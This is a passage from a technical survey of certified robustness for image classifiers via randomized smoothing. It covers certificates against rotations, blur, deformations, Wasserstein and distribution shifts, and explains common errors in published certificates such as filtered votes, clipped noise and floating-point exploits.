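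On a ten-class subset of ImageNet with E = 1.35, the method certified 50% within 30 degrees, which suggests that task difficulty limits it more than image size does. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, because an implementation bug affected the results published at NeurIPS 2020.

### A network that imitates the transformation

Zoom blur, defocus and pixelation have no convenient formula, so there is nothing from which to derive a constant like L. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate the transformation and certify the imitation. The network has the form

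τ(θ, x) = H( F₁(θ) + F₂(x) )

where F₁ encodes the parameter θ, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum into the transformed image. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to θ, and more Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₂ to the hidden sum. If F₁ is linear with matrix A₁, the radius for two classes is Φ⁻¹(p_A)/M*, where

M* = max √( 1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂² )

D measures how far the transformation is from being additive. It is the size of the difference between A₁ and the rate at which the encoding F₂ of an already transformed image changes with the attacker's parameter. For an additive transformation, D is zero, M* is 1/σ₁, and the radius is the usual σ₁Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and D = 0.2, M* is 2.83 and the radius is 29% smaller than it would be with D = 0.

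The hidden noise thus plays the same part as the pixel noise in the other two methods. It covers whatever the parameter noise cannot.

Hao and colleagues certified 44.6% of CIFAR-10 images against zoom blur and 45.3% against pixelation, both with a severity parameter of up to 0.5, and 25.0% against defocus blur with a parameter of up to 5. No earlier method had certified against any of these transformations. For rotation within 10 degrees, the method certified 65.6%, compared with 70.6% for TSS, which has a bound tailored to rotation. The experiments used images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

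The certificate for the real transformation also needs M* and ε, the largest L2 difference between the imitation and the real transformation. This difference reduces the radius to 1 − Aε times its original value, where A is a constant that depends on the imitating network. Both M* and ε are maxima over a continuous range of parameters, and both involve a neural network. A search by sampling or gradient steps can miss the true maximum and overstate the radius, so a reliable certificate needs a proved upper bound on each.

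| Method | Where the noise goes | What limits the interpolation or imitation error | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSS, resolvable changes | Parameter | Nothing needed if the changes combine exactly | Every parameter in the range |
| TSS, rotation and scaling | Pixels | A computed upper bound | Every parameter in the range, from a clean image |
| IndivSPT | Angle and pixels | Interval bound, with the defender's angles sampled | The received image |
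| DistSPT, one E, small images | Angle and pixels | E estimated on a data set | A new image, with the estimated probability |
| DistSPT, ImageNet | Angle and pixels | The worst of 10 random attack angles | Random attacks only |
| GSmooth | Parameter and hidden layer | ε and M* | Every parameter, if both maxima are true bounds |

Every row also has the usual sampling error of the vote. The defender can make this error, unlike the others, as small as desired by drawing more samples. But the attacker chooses the angle, and testing random angles, however many, cannot rule out a bad one between them.

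### Deformations, point clouds and camera motion

A vector-field deformation moves every pixel by its own small displacement, as when a printed page warps. DeformRS (2021) adds noise to the displacements and certifies against deformations up to a certain total size. It also handles families with few parameters, such as rotations and affine maps. When every pixel has its own displacement, the L2 size of a whole-image shift grows with the number of pixels. Shifting a 224 by 224 image by one pixel gives a displacement field of L2 size 224, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one pixel certifies a radius of at most 3.8. This covers a warp of a few pixels in one spot, or a shift of the whole image by a sixtieth of a pixel. Noise on a few shared parameters works far better for whole-image movements.

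DeformRS treats the displacement as an input alongside the clean image, so the attack and the noise add up before a single interpolation. But a deployed system that receives an already deformed image has to interpolate a second time, so the difficulty with rotation returns.

Rotating a point cloud, such as the list of points a laser scanner records, needs no interpolation because the points themselves move. Rotations about one fixed axis are therefore additive, apart from tiny numerical errors. With p_A = 0.99, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 degrees certifies rotations of up to 46 degrees. The same radius applies when the received cloud is already rotated and the certificate must cover the original. Rotations about different axes are harder because their order matters. Turning an object about a vertical axis and then a horizontal one gives a different result from the reverse.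 Any two rotations still combine into a single rotation, so the transformation is resolvable, but its three angles do not add.

Camera motion is harder to certify against than image rotation. When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view, so the new view cannot be computed from the original image alone. Adding noise to the camera's position therefore requires a three-dimensional model of the scene to render the random copies. Without one, a defender can certify only against motions that transform the flat image, such as the camera rolling about its viewing axis.

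## Certifying against Wasserstein changes

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed limiting an attacker by how much brightness they move between pixels and how far they move it. Lp certificates rarely cover shifts, rotations and small distortions, but these changes move brightness only a short way, so they fit within such a limit. The attacker can also move brightness from any pixel to any other, not just shift or rotate the image. A few parameters therefore can't describe the attack, and adding noise to an angle or an offset does not cover it.

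### The cost of moving brightness

The distance compares two images with the same total brightness. Dividing every value by that total makes the values add up to 1, and the share that a pixel holds is its mass. Let Π_ij be the mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij the distance between the two pixels. The Wasserstein distance is

W(x, x′) = the smallest possible value of Σ Π_ij · C_ij

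over all plans Π that turn x into x′. Three pixels in a row show how this differs from L1:

| Change | Masses after the change | L1 size | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Move 0.1 from the left pixel to the middle | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Move 0.1 from the left pixel to the right | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each moved unit adds two to the L1 size, one where it leaves and one where it arrives, however far it travels. The L1 size is therefore at most twice the Wasserstein distance, so an L1 radius of r certifies a Wasserstein radius of r/2.

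Deterministic verifiers do badly against Wasserstein changes. Wong and colleagues point out that interval bounds on the pixels become useless, because even a small radius lets the attacker move all the brightness of any one pixel to its neighbours. An average MNIST digit has the total brightness of about 100 white pixels, so a radius of 0.01 lets the attacker move all the brightness of one white pixel by one position. The intervals must allow for this at every pixel at once, although the attacker can do this to only one.

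### Noise on flows between neighbours

Levine and Feizi (2019) gave the first certificate for this threat model in *Wasserstein Smoothing*. They describe a change as a flow, which lists the net amount that crosses each border between neighbouring pixels. In the example above, moving 0.1 from left to middle is the flow (0.1, 0), and moving it from left to right is (0.1, 0.1). The L1 norms of these flows are 0.1 and 0.2, equal to the Wasserstein distances.

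This holds in general if the distance between pixels is the number of horizontal steps plus vertical steps. Mass that travels three steps crosses three borders, so it adds its amount to the flow's L1 size three times. In a two-dimensional image, many flows produce the same change, since sending mass around a loop of four pixels changes nothing. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest L1 size of any flow that turns x into x′.

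The certificate follows in three steps:

1. Draw independent Laplace noise for every border and apply it to the image as a flow. A 28 by 28 image has 1,512 borders. Each draw takes mass from one pixel and gives it to the next, so the total stays the same.
2. Flows add up, so the argument for additive transformations applies, with the flow as the parameter. The noisy copies of the attacked image x′ are copies of x whose flow is shifted by the smallest flow from x to x′.
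3. That shift has L1 size W(x, x′), so the Laplace L1 radius, b · ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))) for noise of scale b, is also a Wasserstein radius.

In the three-pixel example with b = 0.05 and p_A = 0.95, the radius is 0.115. It covers moving 0.1 of the mass by one pixel but not by two.

Attacks usually use the straight-line distance between pixels, so a diagonal step has length 1.41 instead of the 2 it has under L1 distance. Dividing the certified radius by √2 gives a radius that holds against these attacks.

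Levine and Feizi used an older L1 result from differential privacy, which gives a radius of (b/2) · ln(p_A/(1 − p_A)). At p_A = 0.99 this is 2.3b, while the exact formula gives 3.9b, so a defender can enlarge the published radii without running the classifier again. Uniform noise on the flows would also work, because step 3 accepts any L1 certificate for additive noise. Splitting noise is harder to carry over because it needs a single flow to represent each image, and two images that are close together might get flows that are far apart.

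### What normalization assumes

Dividing each image by its total brightness makes a uniformly dimmed image identical to the original. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) used this fact in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* to attack a network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks. When they divided all pixel values by 30, the network misclassified 86% of the MNIST test images, although each dimmed image was at Wasserstein distance zero from its original.

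The certificate's coverage therefore depends on the classifier. If the classifier first divides its input by the total, dimming does not affect its output. If it works on raw pixels, the certificate holds only against attackers who keep the total fixed, which is the rule Hu and colleagues add to the threat model.

Adding brightness produces a large Wasserstein distance in either case. One extra white pixel on a digit, ten positions away from the strokes, holds about 1% of the new total, and moving that much mass there gives a distance of about 0.1. For colour images, the noise acts on each channel separately and the certificate assumes that each channel keeps its own total, so it doesn't cover attacks that tint the image.

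### How large the radii are

Levine and Feizi trained networks on images with flow noise and certified them with 10,000 noisy copies per image at 95% confidence. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of each flow, as a share of the image's total brightness. The last column shows the results of applying the exact Laplace formula to the same votes.

| Data set | σ | Accuracy | Median radius, published | Median radius, exact formula |
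|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 0.0186 |
| | 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 0.0230 |
| | 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 0.0135 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83.4% | 0.00018 | 0.00032 |
| | 0.0002 | 77.6% | 0.00022 | 0.00038 |
| | 0.0005 | 68.8% | 0.00021 | 0.00029 |

Ordinary Laplace noise on the pixels, converted from L1, reached a median certified radius of at most 0.0062 on MNIST. The conversion accounts for a factor of only √2 in the gap from flow noise. The rest comes from networks classifying more accurately under flow noise. When a patch's pixels are added up, flow noise between pixels inside the patch cancels out, so only noise across the patch's outer border changes the sum. For a patch of k by k pixels, the variance of the sum is 4kσ² with flow noise and k²σ² with pixel noise. Flow noise therefore disturbs single pixels more than pixel noise does, but it disturbs the total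 brightness of patches larger than 4 by 4 less, and the overall brightness of a region probably matters more for recognizing a digit.

The radii are small in absolute terms. Even with the exact formula, the best median radius on MNIST is equivalent to moving about two white pixels by one position. On CIFAR-10, where the colour values of an average image sum to roughly 1,450, it is equivalent to moving about half of one colour value by one position. Shifting an MNIST digit by one pixel has a Wasserstein distance of 1, more than 40 times the best median radius. Flow smoothing therefore can't replace a certificate for translations or rotations, although those changes motivated the threat model.

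### Attacks as a test

Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifiers with Wong and colleagues' method, averaging gradients over 128 noisy copies. On both data sets, the smoothed classifier withstood larger attacks than an undefended network. On MNIST, it was more robust than an adversarially trained network against small attacks but less robust against large ones. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was more robust. The median size of the attacks that the smoothed classifiers withstood was about 100 times their median certified radius.

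Much of that gap may be due to a weak attack. After each step, the attack has to bring the altered image back within the budget, and Wong and colleagues did this approximately. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, found that the approximation left images far inside the allowed region, and wrote an exact version. The table shows the accuracy of undefended networks under both attacks, with Wong and colleagues' own settings for theirs:

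| Data set | Radius | Approximate attack | Exact attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 96.5% | 63.4% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 91.2% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 93.0% | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 85.7% | 3.4% |

The comparison with adversarial training is in doubt for the same reason. Hu and colleagues tested another strong attack on Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. At a radius of 0.26, the network's accuracy was 91% under the old attack and 8% under the new one. The certified radii hold regardless of the attack, but neither group reports attacking a smoothed classifier, so it is unclear which defence is better at large radii.

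A stronger attack must also produce images that satisfy the threat model's constraints. Most attacks, including the one in Levine and Feizi's test, end by clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, which changes both the total brightness and the Wasserstein distance from the original image. Hu and colleagues found that clipping pushed images from strong attacks over the perturbation budget by 50% on average. When Wu and colleagues repaired their images to satisfy every constraint, accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.1 rose from 42.6% to the 63.4% in the table. Anyone testing a defence this way should recompute the distance, total brightness and pixel range of the final image.

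Wu and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on images from their second attack, which is faster than the exact one and nearly as strong. The network kept 56.8% accuracy at radius 0.005 against this attack, the exact one and the approximate one. That radius is 13 times the best median certified radius, but the accuracy is not guaranteed against other attacks.

### Heartbeat recordings

The method should suit time series, which have only one dimension. In one dimension, the flow between two signals with equal totals is unique, each of its entries is the difference between their running totals, and no factor of √2 is lost. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) tried the method on electrocardiograms. Their attack fooled networks on up to 62%, 74% and 100% of the signals in three data sets.

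One evaluation reported limited success with Wasserstein smoothing. It used σ = 0.1 and tested only signals that the attack had already caused to be misclassified, so accuracy without the defence was zero. Smoothing recovered some correct labels when the attack was small. Beyond a distance of about 0.06, the gain was limited and stopped changing. When the attacker could change each time step by up to 0.2, the gain was very small at every distance. Attacked signals at a distance of 0.06 still looked normal to the eye.

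The study's certified accuracies are less informative. They come from class scores averaged over 100 noisy copies at σ = 0.01, and they keep falling until a radius of 0.1. At the usual error rate of 0.001, even if all 100 copies are classified the same way, the exact formula supports a radius of at most 0.014, so certificates beyond that are not statistically justified. The certificate also assumes that the signal's total stays fixed, but the attack as described has no step that ensures this.

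### Shifts of a whole data distribution

Some papers use the same distance for a different threat model, in which the mass that moves consists of images instead of brightness. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) considers a data distribution and a shifted version of it in which every image keeps its label. The Wasserstein distance between the two is the average size of the change per image, when the images are paired to make that average as small as possible. The size of a single change can be its L2 norm or, for example, the strength of a colour shift. The attacker may leave one image unchanged and change another a great deal, provided the average stays within ε.

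Smoothing limits how much accuracy such a shift can cost. The classifier adds noise to each input once and returns the label of that single copy, without a vote. The proof has three steps:

1. Pair each clean image with its shifted version. If they are a distance t apart, the chance of a correct label differs between them by at most ψ(t), the share of one image's noise distribution that does not overlap the other's.
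2. Average over all pairs. The accuracy drops by at most the average of ψ(t).
3. If ψ is concave, the average of ψ(t) is at most ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

For Gaussian noise and L2 changes, ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1. With σ = 0.5 and an average change of 0.25, accuracy falls by at most 20 percentage points. An attacker who produces the same average change by moving only a quarter of the images by 1.0 can lower accuracy by at most 17 points. The proof needs only an overlap bound, so flow noise would give the same kind of guarantee against an attacker who moves brightness between pixels.

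The guarantee covers accuracy over the distribution, not individual predictions, but it requires little computation. Certifying a distribution with 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds, and a deployed classifier runs once per input. The defender still has to choose ε, and it is hard to know in advance how far the data will drift.

Kumar and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 classifiers against changes of colour balance, hue, and brightness with saturation. They define a colour shift as scaling the three channels and then rescaling the image so that its largest value is 1. This avoids clipping and makes two shifts combine exactly. For colour shifts, a classifier that uses one randomly chosen channel kept a certified accuracy of 87.1% at any distance. The same theorem limits attempts to make a data set "unlearnable" by adding small changes to each image before release. If the changes are small,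 a network trained on such data with enough noise must do about as well on clean images as on altered ones.

### What has followed

There appears to be no newer smoothing certificate for either threat model. Later work on distribution shifts has focused on attacks and training. Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, adapted the standard gradient attacks to an average budget, and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) trains networks against such attacks. The attacks in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) reduced one CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 74% to 2% when the average change to an image was limited to 8/255 in L-infinity. The network kept 39% accuracy when every image had to stay within that limit.

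For attacks that move brightness, small radii probably explain the lack of interest. The attacker's budget is a share of the total brightness, which grows with the number of pixels. An L1 certificate based on the vote alone does not grow with it, as Yang and colleagues showed for noise on pixels, and the same seems to hold for flows. The best median radius is 60 times smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and it would be smaller still on photographs of ordinary size. The practical benefit is also modest. Hu and colleagues found that training against Wasserstein attacks rarely helped with real shifts and rotations. The clear exception was blur on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the mildest setting rose from 35% to 70%. Certificates specifically for shifts and blur already exist, with far larger radii.

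## Checking a certificate before relying on it

A certificate combines a lower bound on p_A, a formula that converts the bound into a radius, noise that must match the formula, and a set of changes that should include the real attack. Published certificates have had errors in each of these parts. The checks below follow the order of the calculation because an early error makes the later checks pointless.

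### Does the probability bound apply to the real classifier?

Every radius formula uses p_A, the probability that the base classifier itself returns class A on a randomly perturbed copy of the input. Counting votes gives a valid lower bound on p_A because each vote is one run of that classifier. A method that skips these runs needs another proof that its estimate does not exceed p_A.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces the runs with a calculation:

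1. Run the network once on the clean input, and compute how fast its internal features change with the input.
2. Assume that the features keep changing at that rate however strong the noise is. Noise on the input then becomes Gaussian noise on the class scores.
3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of numbers that add up to 1.
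4. Draw 100,000 lists from it and count how often class A has the highest number.
5. Apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the count and the usual formula to the bound.

Step 5 bounds the probability that A wins a Dirichlet draw. The paper's accuracy theorem compares the Dirichlet distribution only with the distribution from step 2, which already relies on the straight-line assumption. No theorem connects either distribution to the real network's votes, and drawing more lists does not fill this gap. The assumption is reasonable for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 the noise has a typical length of 28, half the distance between an all-black and an all-white image.

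In the paper's own results for CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, classifying 100,000 real noisy copies of each image at σ = 0.5 certified a majority for the correct class on 8.4% of the images. The shortcut certified 85.4% at radius zero for a network trained the same way. With that many copies, the error in p_A is about half a percentage point, so most of the shortcut's certificates must be for majorities that do not exist. Training on noisy images raised the percentage certified by sampling to 63.4% but slightly lowered the shortcut's.

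The shortcut cannot be certified as a classifier either. It builds a new approximation around each input, but the smoothing theorem requires the same base classifier at x and x + δ. For L1 attacks, it also uses only the covariance of the noise, so it computes the same p_A for uniform and Laplace noise of equal variance. The reported 86.1% at L1 radius 0.5 is therefore not a certified accuracy, unlike the 69.8% for sampled uniform noise. Anyone with access can test such a claim by running the model on 1,000 noisy copies of each of a few dozen images and comparing the vote shares with the shortcut's p_A.

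A network that predicts p_A can give a valid guarantee if its predictions are calibrated against real votes. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict p_A in a single pass over the input. On held-out images, it compares each prediction with a lower bound computed from real noisy copies, then chooses an offset large enough to correct nearly all the overestimates. With 999 held-out images and a 5% error allowance, the offset is the 950th smallest overestimate. If the offset is 0.07 and the network predicts 0.97, the method uses 0.90 and reports a radius of 1.28σ.

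This guarantee holds for new images from the same source as the held-out ones. It does not cover attacked images, which do not come from that source, and an attacker can fool the second network, which is an ordinary network. The certificate also describes the smoothed classifier, whereas the deployed system returns the second network's answer, which may change within the radius. The method is useful for estimating certified accuracy on clean data, but it does not protect a system that receives altered images.

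Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrate a low-compute test that does account for altered inputs. On ImageNet at L2 radius 0.14, it approved 56% of the images using 51 network runs per image, compared with 70% and 2,000 runs for the full certificate. It guarantees that, on average over future inputs, at most 5% are both approved and flipped by an attack. If the system approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of the approved answers could be flipped, and these could all belong to one class.

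### Were any noisy copies thrown away?

Some systems count votes only from the noisy copies on which the base classifier is confident. Khilji and colleagues give a counterexample that shows why the usual formula fails for these systems. The input is a single number, the noise is Gaussian with σ = 1, and the classifier returns class 0 for negative numbers and class 1 for positive ones. Its confidence exceeds 90% only below −1 and above 1, so the system discards every copy in between.

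For the input −0.1, the copies divide as follows:

| Noisy copy | Share of all copies | Share of kept copies |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 (class 0) | 18.4% | 57.6% |
| Above 1 (class 1) | 13.6% | 42.4% |
| In between (discarded) | 68.0% | – |

Putting 57.6% into the Gaussian formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.1, because the two tails are equally likely at input 0. A stricter filter increases the error. If the system keeps only copies below −3 and above 3, class 0 gets 66% of the kept votes and the claimed radius rises to 0.41, while the true distance is still 0.1. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any share of the kept votes between one half and 1, some filter puts the boundary arbitrarily close to the input.

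The error arises because a share of the kept copies is a ratio, and its denominator changes as the attacker moves the input. The remedy, dividing by all the copies, gives

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1

which is exact here. The short formula, which needs a majority of all copies, would certify nothing, so the defender needs an upper bound on the runner-up as well. Two are available: one from counting the runner-up's votes directly, and one from subtracting the copies that were either discarded or labelled A from the total. Khilji and colleagues compute both from the same network runs and use the smaller, dividing the allowed error between them.

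The researchers also tested the released image model of AuditVotes, a defence that keeps only noisy copies classified with confidence above 90%. On CIFAR-10 at L2 radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 60.1% when computed from the share of kept votes, 32.0% with the correct count, and 39.2% for the same network without any filter. For 12 of 128 images chosen in advance, they found a label change inside the claimed radius.

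Discarding is safe if the kept region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The kept region in the example has two separate pieces, so it is not convex. Safety for a non-convex region needs its own proof. Sampling until a fixed number of copies has passed the filter also invalidates the usual bound, because the total number of draws is then random.

### Does the computed noise match the noise in the proof?

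Many systems clip noisy pixels back to the range from 0 to 1. This is harmless because the theorem allows the base classifier to begin with any fixed operation on the noisy image. Clipping the noise before adding it, however, can invalidate the certificate. If a program limits each noise value to the range from −3σ to 3σ, about eight of the 3,072 values in a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image hit the limit and lie exactly 3σ from their clean values. A base classifier could return A whenever it finds a pixel value exactly 3σ from its value in x. A would then get 99.97% of the votes at x, and the formula would give a radius of about 3.5σ, but a tiny change to every pixel of x would leave A with almost no votes.

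Ordinary computer arithmetic causes a similar problem. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding noise to a pixel rounds the result, and the rounding depends on the pixel's value. Voráček and Hein (2022) used this rounding to produce false certificates in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*.

An example with four significant digits shows how a classifier can exploit this. Suppose the pixel is 0.8235 and the noise is 0.01234. The sum, 0.83584, is rounded to 0.8358. Subtracting 0.8235 and adding it back returns 0.8358 unchanged. If the pixel is 0, the noisy value is 0.01234. Subtracting 0.8235 gives −0.8112 after rounding, and adding it back gives 0.0123 instead of 0.01234. The classifier can therefore tell which pixel value the noise was added to by checking whether subtracting and adding 0.8235 changes the noisy value.

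Voráček and Hein used this test as a base classifier, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies. At a pixel value of 210/255, it returned class 1 every time, and a simple bound gave a certified radius of 1.26. At pixel value 0, which is 0.82 away and so inside that radius, class 1 got only 46% of the votes. The effect is stronger in high dimension because the test can examine every pixel. With σ = 1, a version for whole images gave a certified radius of 3.81 around any chosen image, yet raising 512 random values by 1/255, an L2 change below 0.09, cut the class's share of the votes to at most 20%.

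Ordinary networks probably do not behave like this, and the two researchers found no substantial difference between sound and unsound certificates on the networks they tested. The danger is that a supplier who wants to pass an audit could build such a network deliberately. The researchers show that a network made of standard layers could receive false certificates for every image in a known test set and behave normally on all other inputs.

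Their remedy rounds each noisy value to a whole brightness level, from well below black to well above white. The program draws these values directly, using random integers and exactly computed probabilities, so no rounding error depends on the image. Certification took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82, and certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. That speed depends on reusing one set of noise for all images, but drawing new noise for each image took 31.7 seconds. Reuse is fine for measuring accuracy on a test set, but a deployed system should draw fresh noise, because an attacker who knows the noise can search for inputs on which the sampled vote is misleading.

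The proof also assumes that each vote depends only on its own noisy copy of the input. A base classifier that returned one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards would get false certificates. A more likely fault is a normalization layer left in training mode, which makes each output depend on the other copies in the batch.

Other departures from the proof depend on the type of noise. Additive uniform noise needs independent values. A rotation certificate needs a proved bound on the interpolation error, and an estimate from random angles is not enough. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that noise whose strength depends on the input gives a sound certificate if the strength is constant throughout the certified region. A report that uses such noise should include a proof of this condition for each input.

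### Does the certified set contain the expected attack?

Converting the expected attack into the certificate's units is often enough to tell whether the certificate covers it. A 32 by 32 sticker on a photograph changes 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 0.5 gives an L2 size of 28, far above the maximum radius of 3.8 that smoothing can certify with 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 1.

A defender who expects more than one kind of attack can combine certificates. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) runs two votes on the same network, one with Gaussian noise and one with uniform noise. If both votes return the same class, the method reports the larger of the two radii for each norm. If they return different classes, it abstains. If only one vote abstains, it uses the other. On CIFAR-10, adding the uniform vote raised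 the average certified L1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783 and left the L2 average at 0.742.

The guarantee stated for these rules is slightly too strong. Suppose the Gaussian vote, with σ = 0.6, certifies class A to an L2 radius of 1.0, while the uniform vote's certificate converts to an L2 radius of only 0.02. After an L2 change of 0.9, the Gaussian vote must still favour A, but A's share may be as low as 57%. If the system uses only 100 copies to make a prediction, the Gaussian vote will probably abstain at that share. The uniform vote may return B, in which case the rules would also return B. Returning a class only when both votes agree on it fixes this problem. Within the larger radius, the system then returns A or abstains, apart from the usual sampling error. The certificate still covers only an L1 attack or an L2 attack, not one after the other at full strength.

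In June 2025, Cullen and colleagues raised the broadest objection, arguing that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. One problem, which they call "detection without distinction", is that a system can certify an input without being able to tell whether someone has already altered it. They also object that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

Zargarbashi and colleagues describe a rule that partly answers the first objection. The system certifies the input as received and abstains if the certified radius is smaller than the attacker's budget. Suppose the budget is an L2 change of 0.5 and the received image has a certified radius of at least 0.5 for class B. The clean image is within 0.5 of the received one, so it is also classified as B. The certificate does not show whether an attack took place, but it does show that no attack within the budget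 changed the answer.

Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 can overstate how often a system answers correctly under attacks of that size if the system abstains whenever the radius is below 0.5. An image with a radius of 0.9 keeps its label under every such attack, but the attacked copy may have a radius of only 0.4, so an attacker can make the system abstain without changing the label. To guarantee an answer, the clean image needs a radius of 1.0, twice the attack budget. Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifiers have a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1.0, compared with 49% at 0.5.

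The rest of the objection stands, since the rule gives no protection against an attacker who exceeds the budget. A certificate covers only perturbations within a given set, so relying on it requires evidence that attackers will stay within that set.

### What a report should state

Certified accuracies are hard to compare on their own. Nandi and colleagues give an example with L1 attacks on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.25, Gaussian noise had a larger average certified radius than uniform noise (0.430 versus 0.331), but its classifier labelled fewer clean images correctly (76% versus 86%). Raising the uniform noise to σ = 1 lowered its clean accuracy to 75% and increased its average radius to 0.967.

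| Item | What to state | Example of what goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The allowed changes, and whether the certificate starts from the clean or the received input | A blur radius of 3.9 from a clean image can be 0.68 from a received one |
| Units | The range of the input values when the noise is added | A radius of 0.5 measured after dividing pixels by 0.25 is 0.125 in the original units |
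| Noise | Its distribution and strength in training and in certification, plus any filtering or rounding | Certifying a network trained at σ = 1 with σ = 0.8 raised its average L2 radius from 0.492 to 0.531 |
| Sample count | The copies used for the bound, including discarded ones | With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, any Gaussian radius above 2.46σ is an error |
| Failure rate | The rate, and whether it applies to each input or to an average over inputs | At 0.001 per input, a test on 10,000 images may include about ten false certificates |
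| Clean accuracy | The accuracy of the same smoothed classifier that produced the radii | A curve made from the best model at each radius describes no single classifier |
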